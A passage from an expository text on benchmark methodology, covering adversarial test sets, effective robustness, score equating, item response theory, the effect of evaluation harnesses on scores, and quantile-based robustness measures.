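### A two-level design

A more elaborate design can reduce the guaranteed error to order ε³. The organisers run three rounds and take a majority vote, g₀. Annotators find g₀'s failures, the organisers add these to the starting data, and another three rounds produce a second vote, g₁. The organisers then add g₁'s failures too and run three more rounds to get g₂. The final answer is the majority vote of g₀, g₁ and g₂.

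Each of the three votes has an error of order ε². Because developers train the later classifiers partly on the earlier votes' failures, a later vote is wrong on only a fraction of order ε of those failures. The chance that two votes are wrong together is therefore of order ε² × ε = ε³. Reaching ε⁴ would require an error of order ε² on the earlier failures, but the training only limits it to order ε.

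The constants matter a great deal. The proofs give these upper limits, again assuming that D₀ and D are the same:

| ε, error of one classifier | Three rounds, 11ε² | Two levels, 543ε³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 54% |
| 5% | 2.75% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.05% |

The two-level guarantee is better only when ε is below about 2%, so a team whose classifiers are wrong 5% of the time has no proven reason to choose the two-level design. The limits are loose, so the design could work better in practice, but it takes nine sequential rounds of model building.

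### Random labels and other idealisations

Label noise makes repeated rounds worse because no classifier can learn random answers. Suppose 6% of a two-answer dataset has random labels and ε is 1%. The first classifier disagrees with half of the random labels, or 3% of the data, but makes real mistakes on at most about 1%. Random labels therefore account for at least three-quarters of its apparent failures. After one round, they make up at least 40% of the mixture, up from 6%. Shirali and colleagues prove that this concentration can last for a number of rounds proportional to the noise rate divided by ε. Checking labels carefully reduces the problem but cannot settle truly ambiguous examples.

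The theory's negative result is stronger because it holds under several idealised assumptions. In practice, annotators find the failures that are easiest to think of, datasets are finite, and a perfect classifier rarely exists. If progress can stall even without these problems, adding them gives no reason to expect steady progress.

Other idealisations also limit how well the result applies in practice. The proof uses a specially chosen population and an unlucky sequence of classifiers, while real training methods don't tend to preserve one small group of errors. It also holds ε fixed, but developers introduce larger models and better training methods between rounds, which could reduce ε. Halving ε would cut the ε²/8 floor to a quarter of its value. The result is therefore a good reason to doubt that further rounds will automatically keep helping, but it is a poor way to predict the accuracy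 of future models.

In the theory, a benchmark's quality also depends on the models that developers train on it. Those models could be excellent even if the benchmark is an unfair test for comparing them.

### The objection to adversarial test sets

Bowman and Dahl argue that adversarial test sets reward models for being "different without being better". Suppose model M fails on 10 of 100 representative items and model N fails on 20, with five failures in common. On a test set made up of M's 10 failures, M would score 0% and N would score 50%, even though N fails twice as often on the representative items.

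| Test | Items | M's accuracy | N's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 100 | 90% | 80% |
| M's failures | 10 | 0% | 50% |
| N's failures | 20 | 75% | 0% |
| Failures of either model | 25 | 60% | 20% |
| Failures of both models | 5 | 0% | 0% |

M gets every item wrong on the test made from its own failures. N gets half of them right because some of its mistakes are different, and its 15 other failures are not in the test. A third model that failed on 30 items that M got right would score 100%.

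Developers could exploit a test built from examples that a target model gets wrong. Bowman and Dahl suggest that someone might train a new model on data that excludes whatever the target learned from, so that the two make different mistakes. The new model could top the leaderboard without being more accurate on ordinary examples. The test also stops measuring any skill that the target has mastered, so a later model could lack one of those skills without scoring lower.

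A model that does better on ordinary tests can do worse on examples written to fool it. In round 2 of Adversarial NLI, writers targeted a version of RoBERTa that had outscored BERT on SNLI (92.8% to 91.3%) and MNLI (about 91% to 87%). On the round 2 test set of 1,000 items, this version scored 19.3% and BERT scored 28.9%, a gap far too large to be sampling error. Both scores are below the 33% expected from guessing, so BERT's higher score doesn't show that it understood the passages better.

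Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the objection on a larger scale. They used the AFLite algorithm to remove easy items from four existing language datasets. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on a target model's internal representations of the items, removes the items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats the process on the rest. They did this with 18 target models and tested all 18 on each filtered set.

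Filtering with stronger target models left harder items. Most of the tested models had scored 80–90% on MNLI, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest target. The ranking of the tested models also changed with the target. When a tested model shared its underlying model with the target, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose.

Some of this instability is noise rather than unfairness, because once every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few items can change the order. The target model's consistent fall is stronger evidence of bias. Phang and colleagues found similar signs in datasets that people had written to fool a model, but that evidence is thinner because they tested only two of the target models.

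Filtering also favoured items that human annotators had disagreed on. A low score on these items may reflect doubtful labels instead of a weak model.

Bowman adds in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks* that accuracy on these tests has no clear meaning. Even a competent person would score 0% on a test made up only of questions where they had made a mistake or a debatable judgement. A low score on an adversarial test is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the skill being tested.

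### Replies to the objection

Kiela and colleagues defend adversarial collection by arguing that worst-case performance matters more than average accuracy in critical systems. This is a good reason to look for a model's failures but a weaker reason to test a different model on them, because they may not include that model's worst cases.

Using several models to find the examples can help. Dynabench's fourth round of natural language inference used two models with different designs. In the example of M and N, a test that includes every item either model fails ranks them correctly, because it counts all of their mistakes. On a test limited to items that fool both, both would score zero. But pooling failures gives a fair comparison only between the models in the pool. A new model that failed only on 15 of the other 75 items would score 100%, although it is less accurate than M. Phang and colleagues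 expect varied target models to reduce the bias, but not the excess of items with disputed labels.

Organisers can mix ordinary examples with the adversarial ones. Kiela and colleagues planned to combine invented sentences with ones from existing texts. The share of ordinary items has to be large. If the organisers add k ordinary items to M's ten failures, M is expected to get 0.9k items right and N 5 + 0.8k. M moves ahead only when k is more than 50, so adversarial items would have to make up less than a sixth of this test. Reporting accuracy separately on the two parts, like reporting it by difficulty, avoids having to find the right mixture.

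**Researchers can use the failures for training and diagnosis.** Bowman accepts both uses, and Wallace and colleagues' experiment supports the first. For diagnosis, *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) proposed labels for the kinds of reasoning that each example in Adversarial NLI requires, such as reasoning about numbers. Labels like these can show which skills a model is weak in. Researchers can then collect a representative test of those skills, without using any model's answers to select the items.

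For the bird benchmark, the organisers could invite birdwatchers to find photographs that fool classifier B. If many of these showed juveniles, the organisers could commission a separate test using a random sample of the uploaded photographs of juveniles. B would not score zero by design on this test, and it could be compared fairly with other classifiers.

Bowman and Dahl propose another option, which is to compare how hard it is to find valid failures for each model. In the example, someone trying items at random would find failures 10% of the time against M and 20% against N, which ranks the models correctly. The confirmed failure rates in Adversarial NLI measure this, but they came from rounds that differed in pay and limits on tries. For a fair comparison, the organisers should assign the same writers to models at random and not tell the writers which model they are facing.

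### Automating the search for failures

Programs can now do much of the writers' work. AutoBencher, the 2025 question generator described earlier, searches for topics on which models score poorly. It selects whole topics instead of single questions, which makes the bias less extreme. A model that scores poorly on a topic can still answer many questions about it correctly, so the selection does not guarantee a score of zero. But the models that guide the search still influence which topics enter the test.

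Automatic selection can also collect faulty items faster than people can check them. Guo's audit of ImageNet-Hard and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, both described earlier, found many faults among items that models had failed. In both cases, a model's failure was a good reason to check the item, but did not prove that the model was at fault.

A large search can also turn up false weaknesses by chance. Suppose a program tests a model on 40 topics with 50 questions each, and the model's true accuracy is 80% on every topic. The lowest of the 40 scores will average about 67% by chance alone. If the program reports the lowest-scoring topic, it will show a 13-point weakness that does not exist, and searching more topics would make the false weakness look larger.

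To correct this, the organisers should separate the search from the measurement. Once the program has chosen a topic, they should generate new questions on it, have people check the answers, and keep every valid question whether or not a model gets it right. In the example, accuracy on the new questions would return to about 80%. If it instead stayed near 67%, the organisers would have found a real weakness on that topic. They would still need a representative sample of topics to estimate how often such weaknesses occur.

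## Telling a harder test from a less robust model

Between spring and late summer of the first year, classifier B's accuracy on the bird benchmark fell from 95% to 84%. The late-summer photographs may have been harder for any classifier, or B may not be robust to something new in them, such as juvenile plumage. B's scores would look the same in both cases. Classifier A lost only two points over the same period, which suggests a weakness in B, but A could be unusually good at young birds.

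Organisers can get better evidence of whether a test is harder or a model is less robust by comparing the model with many others, linking benchmark versions through shared items or models, and keeping testing conditions the same.

### Effective robustness

Suppose model E goes from 80% on a standard test to 75% on a shifted one, while model F goes from 90% to 76%. F is still slightly more accurate, but it lost 14 points and E lost only 5. Ranking models by shifted accuracy favours those that were better to begin with, but the size of the drop can also mislead, because the usual drop can depend on a model's starting accuracy.

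Effective robustness corrects for the starting point. It is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁(f) is model f's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with a standard accuracy of x usually reach. To estimate β, researchers run a group of reference models on both tests and fit a line to the results.

For example, the line from the ImageNet replication predicts 68.6% on the new test for a model with 80% on the original. If the model scores 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points. It lost eight points, but reference models with the same starting accuracy lose 11.4. The new test is therefore harder for models in general, and this model loses less accuracy on it than most. A score of 65% would have meant an effective robustness of −3.6 points.

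Both accuracies contain sampling error. With 50,000 photographs in the standard test and 10,000 in the shifted one, the standard error of the 3.4 points is about 0.5 points. With 2,000 photographs in each test, the size of one version of the bird benchmark, it is about 1.4 points. Any uncertainty in the line adds to these errors.

A straight line fitted to percentages can also give impossible predictions. The replication's CIFAR-10 line, for example, predicts −5% for a model that scores 40% on the original test. Researchers therefore often fit the line to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy, and then convert the prediction back to a percentage. This formula turns 50% into 0, 80% into 1.39 and 99% into 4.60.

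### 204 models under 213 test conditions

Taori, Dave and colleagues used this measure in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, a study of 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions that produced about a billion predictions. They list 78 standard models, 86 whose developers had tried to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. These counts add up to 194, ten fewer than the total. They fitted the line to the standard models only.

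The artificial shifts included 38 kinds of corruption, pictures redrawn in other styles, and attacks. The seven natural shifts used unaltered images. The line fitted well for the four natural shifts that were new datasets. The last column gives r², the share of the variation in accuracy on the shifted data that the line accounts for.

| Shifted test | Source of the images | r² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | A repeat of ImageNet's collection procedure | 1.00 |
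| ObjectNet | Household objects in random poses | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Single video frames | 0.95 |
| YTBB-Robust | Single frames from another video collection | 0.83 |

On the other datasets, a model's accuracy on the standard test data almost determined its accuracy on the shifted data, whatever the model's design. The fit was poorer on YTBB-Robust, probably because its categories match ImageNet's badly.

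Most attempts to make models more robust helped little or not at all on these four datasets. Training on more data was the main exception, but the gains were small and inconsistent. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and one trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. Of two models trained on the same 300 million images from Google, one had 1.1 points and the other −0.23. In the best case on ImageNet-V2, extra data reduced the drop from 8.6 points to 7.5.

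Two further natural shifts tested consistency across video. For each clip, Taori and colleagues scored the classifier on whichever neighbouring frame it handled worst. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other. A useful treatment should also raise *relative* robustness, which is the shifted accuracy of a treated model minus that of the same model without the treatment. For ResNet-50 models, adversarial training gave an average relative robustness of −8.5 points on the first set and −0.7 on the second. It had lowered standard accuracy so much that the line predicted low shifted accuracy for these models, and they exceeded that prediction while still doing worse than untreated models.

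The link between artificial and natural robustness is mostly weak, as described earlier, but ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, is a partial exception. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7 on this set. The weak link is therefore more typical of newly collected photographs than of artwork. All of these models date from 2020 or earlier, so the individual scores are out of date, but the method is still in use, for example in Guo's 2026 audit of ImageNet-Hard.

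### When the line misleads

The seventh natural shift, ImageNet-A, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the rate for guessing among 200 classes. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet corresponded to at least eight on ImageNet-A. A single line fitted to all these results would be too high in the middle and too low at both ends, so models near ResNet-50 would appear fragile only because of how the dataset's creators chose the photographs. Taori and colleagues fitted two lines instead.

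Other shifts can break the pattern without such filtering. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found strong correlations between standard and shifted accuracy on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on satellite images and on the camera-trap photographs of iWildCam. The correlations held across model designs, training settings and amounts of training data. They were weaker for some artificial corruptions and for Camelyon17, the tissue slides from five hospitals.

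In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues later reported real datasets on which the relationship was reversed. They argued that earlier surveys could have missed such cases because of how they selected models. The relationship could reverse if, for example, a classifier gains accuracy at familiar hospitals by relying on the colour of their stains, which then misleads it at a new hospital. A designer should therefore plot the reference models for each new shift before calculating any model's distance from a line.

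The reference models also need to be comparable with the model under test. Image–text models such as CLIP, which learn from captioned pictures on the web, seemed to have large effective robustness when researchers compared them with models trained on ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) questioned this comparison because ImageNet matches the training data of only one of the two groups. The paper proposed predicting shifted accuracy from several standard tests that together cover the training data of all the models. Under this method, the advantage of the CLIP-like models shrank.

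For example, suppose a web-trained model scores 70% on ImageNet and 65% on a new set of web photographs. If the ImageNet-V2 line applied, it would predict a score of 57.5% on the new set, so the model's effective robustness would be 7.5 points. But if models with the same accuracies on *both* ImageNet and a sample of captioned web pictures usually score 63% on the new set, the model's advantage is only two points. The other 5.5 came from familiarity with web pictures. An agency that will run the model on web pictures still benefits from that familiarity, so the smaller figure is more useful for explaining performance than for choosing a model.

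A deeper problem is that measuring against the line counts any weakness shared by all the reference models as test difficulty. An ordinary classifier that loses 11 points on ImageNet-V2 has an effective robustness of about zero, yet trained people lost less than one point on the same photographs. Effective robustness can show that a model is more fragile than the reference models, but not whether they are all fragile.

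### Consistency and task performance

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that one kind of robustness in language models, giving the same answer when the prompt or randomness setting changes, largely follows from accuracy. They tested nine open-weight models on six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science. Each model answered 100 questions per dataset under 24 conditions, combining two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise in the prompt and two settings for randomness in the answers. A question counted as consistent only if all 24 answers agreed.

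A model's accuracy on a dataset explained 92.4% of the variance in its consistency, with a fitted slope of 1.05. On the film reviews, where every model was 95–97% accurate, consistency ranged from 81% to 94%. If errors had been independent across the 24 answers, the same accuracy would have given a consistency of only 33–54%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models become consistent on a task as they master it, and that measuring robustness may deserve less emphasis.

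The correlation is convincing, but the advice goes too far. Independent answers are a weak baseline, because 24 answers to one question share that question's difficulty. Average accuracy also ranges from 45% to 97% across the datasets, so much of the correlation probably comes from differences between tasks. Someone choosing a model for a single task needs to know how much consistency differs between models of similar accuracy, and the difference can be large. On the reading test BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but their consistency was 78% and 56%.

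As with ImageNet-P, a model can also be consistently wrong. In another set of results that the paper analyses, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models on questions about financial tables (4%) but the highest robustness score (63%). That score measures how little a model's results vary, so a model that is nearly always wrong scores high.

The 24 variations also keep the meaning of each question the same. They test how rewording affects a model's performance, whereas a new hospital or season brings different questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues exclude strong attacks and changes of meaning from their conclusion.

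### Linking versions through anchors

Examination boards face a similar problem when one year's students take a different test from the previous year's. Score equating converts a score on one version of a test into the equivalent score on another. *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026) describes the usual designs. If the groups taking the two versions are equally able, any difference between their scores comes from the tests. If the groups may differ in ability, examiners give both a common set of questions, called an anchor test.

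Benchmark organisers have an advantage over examiners, because they can run the same unchanged models on both versions. Students would learn from the first test, but a classifier with fixed parameters does not. Suppose that ten such classifiers average 90% on the spring version of the bird benchmark, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and 84% on the summer version, with a standard deviation of 5. Linear equating treats two scores as equivalent when they lie the same number of standard deviations from their averages:

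spring equivalent = 90 + (4/5) × (summer score − 84).

A classifier's score of 86% on the summer version of the benchmark is equivalent to 91.6% on the spring version. If the classifier scored 94% in spring, the change of version doesn't explain 2.4 points of its drop.

Equating and effective robustness can give slightly different answers from the same data. Equating converts a spring score of 94% to 89% for summer. Effective robustness uses a regression line, which predicts a score closer to the average whenever the two sets of scores correlate imperfectly. With a correlation of 0.8, it would predict 88%, so the classifier's shortfall would be two points instead of three.

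Anchor items are useful when nobody can rerun the old models, for example because their developers have withdrawn them. The organisers mix some old photographs into the new version and compare the older and newer groups of classifiers on those. Here are invented average accuracies for the two groups.

| Group | Anchor photographs | Rest of the version it took |
|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers, first version | 88% | 85% |
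| Newer classifiers, second version | 92% | 84% |

The newer classifiers are four points better on the shared photographs, so we would expect them to score about 89% on the rest of the first version. They scored 84% on the rest of the second, which suggests that it is five points harder. They seem slightly worse in the last column because it doesn't account for this difference in difficulty.

This calculation assumes that the four-point advantage on the anchors also holds for the rest of the test. If the old photographs were public and three of the four points came from memorising them, the true advantage would be one point and the second version would be only two points harder. Leaked anchors make new tests look harder than they are, which leads evaluators to blame the test for a new model's poor score. Photographs from a hidden reserve are safer anchors than published ones.

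Without anchors, examiners can match groups on background information such as school grades. This assumes that people with the same grades would have the same spread of scores on a given test, whichever group they belong to. Vařejková and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail if the background information comes from different tests. They propose equating that information first, which reduced bias in their simulations, especially when the background scores were closely related to the main test. Matching models by their LiveBench scores would have the same problem if the scores came from different releases.

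### Item response theory

Equating works with total scores. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing too, models each answer. In a common version, the probability that model m answers item i correctly is

P = σ(aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where θₘ is the model's ability, bᵢ the item's difficulty and aᵢ a slope that shows how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The formula resembles the earlier one for picture difficulty, with a slightly different curve.

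If the anchor items have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, a classifier that gets 73% of them right has an ability of 1, because σ(1) is 0.73. If it gets 50% of the new items right, their difficulty is also 1, assuming the classifier has no particular weakness on them. In practice, organisers would estimate the difficulty from many classifiers. A better classifier that gets 88% of the anchors right has an ability of 2, so the formula predicts that it will get 73% of the new items right. If it gets only 60%, the 13-point shortfall is a weakness that the items' general difficulty does not explain.

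The main assumption is that one number describes each model's ability, so that items differ in difficulty in the same way for every model. Late-summer photographs violate this if they are hard for B but easy for other classifiers of the same ability. Organisers can still use the method then to look for groups of items on which a model does much worse than its ability predicts.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

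Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar formula to whole benchmarks. They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. Using whole-benchmark scores let them include many benchmarks for which nobody had published answers to individual questions.

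The data alone cannot determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the zero point and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an older language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Models tested on several benchmarks provide the links between them, so they left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

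On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, the formula predicts scores of about 17% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. If GPT-5 scored only 70%, the gap would suggest that it is weak at whatever the benchmark tests. Ho and colleagues found gaps between predicted and actual scores that a single capability score would hide. Several Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests the interpretation of images, while Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

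Changing the benchmark that set the scale had very little effect on the estimates, but changing which benchmarks were included in the fit had more. Ho and colleagues dropped random subsets of benchmarks 100 times and recalculated how quickly the leading models were improving. The full data gave 0.55 units a year, and 95% of the repeats fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend is therefore fairly stable, but this does not show that the estimate of each model's capability is equally stable. Dropping benchmarks at random also keeps roughly the same mix of subjects, so it cannot reveal a bias in the whole collection, which Ho and colleagues suspect leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

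The difficulty of new benchmarks is especially hard to estimate. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores barely distinguish a hard benchmark from an extremely hard one, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of recent benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves also doubles its weight in the fit, a problem discussed in the section on choosing benchmarks.

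They also checked whether developers' attention to particular benchmarks distorted the scale. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers had reported than on the others, or about a fifth of a year's progress at 0.55 units a year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, so the result is weak evidence of tuning. However, with only 19 benchmarks, the check could easily have missed a modest effect.

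Many of the scores came from outside sources that had tested models in different ways, and Ho and colleagues used the highest score when they had several. A model would then seem more capable than it was if its developer had found a particularly good test set-up.

### Holding the testing conditions fixed

The set-up of a test can greatly change a model's score, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, scored by comparing the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. A model plays them through a harness, a program that passes it the state of the game, carries out its moves and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same games.

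The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long histories. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
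|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. The gap is 35.9 points when both use maximum effort and 80.5 points at low effort, so no fixed correction could convert scores from one harness to the other, even for this one model.

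Mixing the harnesses also distorted comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still much better on that harness, but the mixed comparison overstated its lead by about 37 points.

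OpenAI had already objected to the Standard results in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed histories. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's later results for Astra fit it. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the same harness can suit some models better than others.

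Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, recommend that testers first decide what they are comparing. To compare models, they should give each one the same harness, tools, computing budget and scoring program. To compare complete systems, they should let each developer supply its own harness and fix only the outside rules. To measure robustness, they should keep the model or system the same and vary conditions listed in advance. On this view, both Astra scores are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize now reports both kinds with labels.

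Keeping the harness fixed is not always enough, because the test environment can change too. Zhu and colleagues give the example of BrowseComp, in which models search the live web. Its questions stay the same, but a model tested a year later will find different pages. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents, which makes models easier to compare but no longer tests how they cope with a changing web. A tester could measure that by running the same model on copies of the collection from different dates.

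### Correcting a benchmark between versions

The answer key can also change. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to part of the set. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

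In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. Corrections on this scale could change a model's score substantially. Suppose a model had solved 15 of the 50, none of them faulty, for a score of 30%. Removing the seven problems raises its score to 15 out of 43, or 35%. If the model can also solve all 12 corrected problems, its score rises to 63%, although the model has not changed. Anyone who compared an old model's score on the first version with a new model's score on the second could mistake such an increase for progress.

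Epoch AI reduced this risk by running older models on the corrected set. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements, reports higher scores and broadly similar rankings. The older models' results serve as anchors for comparing new scores.

An earlier repair shows how to do this with little effort. In January 2026, according to the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI found faults affecting two problems. The scoring program for one was wrong, so Epoch AI rescored the stored answers. The other question was itself wrong, which made the stored answers useless, so Epoch AI reran that problem on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Leaving out the weaker models saved effort and probably changed little, since only two of the stronger ones solved the corrected problem. To be able to rescore, organisers need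 to keep every model's full answers as well as its scores.

### When the methods disagree

The methods work best together because each can detect something another would miss. If the bird benchmark's organisers run several unchanged classifiers on both old and new photographs, the pattern of results narrows down the cause.

| Old photographs, run again | New photographs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
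| All classifiers score as before | All score lower | The new version is harder, or the classifiers share a weakness |
| All score as before | One scores much lower than the rest | That classifier is fragile to the change |
| All score lower | All score lower | The testing conditions changed |
| One scores higher than before | It gains nothing | Its developers retrained it, and it may have seen the old photographs |

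For example, suppose a classifier scored 91% in spring and 80% in summer, and the organisers changed their image-processing software in between. With the new software, it scores 89% on the spring photographs. The reference group's results predict that a classifier with that score will get 83% on the summer photographs. Of the 11-point drop, two points come from the software, six from the harder version and three from the classifier's own weakness.

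Adding up the parts assumes that the causes act separately. Astra's results show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Its score rose by 81.1 points when it moved from the Standard harness at low effort to the Provider Adapter at maximum effort. If we change the harness first, the harness accounts for 80.5 points and effort for 0.6. If we change effort first, effort accounts for 45.2 points and the harness for 35.9. When two conditions change together, organisers should test all four combinations and report the results.

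A weakness that all the models share is harder to detect, because the reference line, the equated scores and the item difficulties all come from models. If every available classifier learned from photographs of adult birds, all of these methods would rate the late-summer version as difficult. The organisers could check by asking birdwatchers from outside the annotation panel to name 500 photographs from each version. At around 90% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between versions would be about two points. If these birdwatchers did equally well on both while the classifiers lost six points, most of that loss would probably reflect a weakness shared by the classifiers.

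## Measuring robustness with a distribution of accuracies

A model with a higher average score can have lower worst scores, as with the two bird classifiers in the first section. To compare such models, we need to define the spread of scores precisely and decide which part of it matters.

Let Q be a population of benchmark versions, and let a(f, B) be the accuracy of model f on version B. If we draw B at random from Q, a(f, B) is a random variable, and we call its distribution the accuracy distribution of f. For the bird benchmark, Q might include versions for every quarter in which an agency could use the classifier. A later section explains how to choose Q.

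The cumulative curve gives the share of versions on which the model's accuracy is at most t:

F(t) = P[a(f, B) ≤ t].

The quantile accuracy at share s is the largest t for which

P[a(f, B) ≥ t] ≥ s.

A classifier with a 90% quantile accuracy of 83% therefore scores at least 83% on nine versions out of ten.

### Judging a model by a quantile

The idea comes from Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, who wanted to train models that work in new environments, such as an unfamiliar hospital or camera trap. They measure a model's risk in each environment, which is its average loss, a penalty for poor predictions. A population Q of environments then gives each model a distribution of risks. A model generalises with risk t at level α if

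P[risk ≤ t] ≥ α,

and the smallest such t is its α-quantile risk. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is just the error rate, so a 0.9-quantile risk of 17% is the same thing as a 90% quantile accuracy of 83%.

Eastwood and colleagues chose a quantile as a compromise between average and worst-case performance. A model with the best average can still do badly in a large group of environments. Preparing for the worst possible environment is impossible without limits on how environments can differ, and it tends to produce overly cautious models. Developers can choose how cautious to be by setting the quantile level, α. At 0.5 they judge the model by its median environment, and at 1 by the worst one that has any chance of occurring.

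The paper's training method, EQRM, estimates the risk distribution from the training environments and adjusts the model to lower the chosen quantile. To get a smooth distribution from a few risks, it replaces each risk with a small bell curve and adds the curves together. The smooth distribution extends beyond the highest observed risk, so the method allows for future environments where the model does worse than in any training environment.

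Eastwood and colleagues also prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the amount of data grows. More examples per environment make the estimated risk more accurate, while more environments make the share α more accurate. With few environments, a value reported as the 90% quantile might be the 80% quantile, however many examples each environment contains.

If each version is an independent draw, the chance that all K versions miss the worst tenth of Q is 0.9^K, which is 35% for ten versions. Organisers need 29 versions to be 95% sure that, on at least nine-tenths of future versions, the model's accuracy will be no lower than the lowest they have seen. The bird benchmark would take more than seven years to reach that number.

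### Results on camera traps and molecules

Eastwood and colleagues tested EQRM on iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset described earlier, using 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. IRM is an older method that looks for patterns that hold in every environment. Lower risks are better.

| Training method | Mean risk | Median | 0.9 quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
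| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| EQRM, α = 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

IRM is worse than ordinary training on the mean, the median and the worst camera, but better at the 0.9 quantile. The methods in the last two rows have almost the same mean risk, but their risks on the worst camera differ by nearly one unit. However, the 0.9 quantile depends on about five of the 48 cameras. Eastwood and colleagues also warn that the test cameras may not be drawn at random from the same population as the training cameras, because WILDS tends to have harder test domains.

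"Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization" concludes that earlier studies had missed real progress by reporting only averages. The camera results support this only partly, since EQRM also had a lower average risk. The second dataset, OGB-MolPCBA, which consists of groups of molecules, fits the argument better. EQRM at α = 0.99 had a slightly higher mean risk than ordinary training (0.053 against 0.051) but less than half the worst-case risk (7.16 against 16.04). However, the 43,793 test groups contain only 3.6 molecules each on average, so the worst risk could come from a single odd molecule. The 0.9 quantile of risk is more reliable, and EQRM lowered it only modestly, from 0.13 to 0.11.

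The published figures for IRM on the molecules are unusable. They repeat its camera-trap quantiles exactly, and the mean is lower than the minimum.

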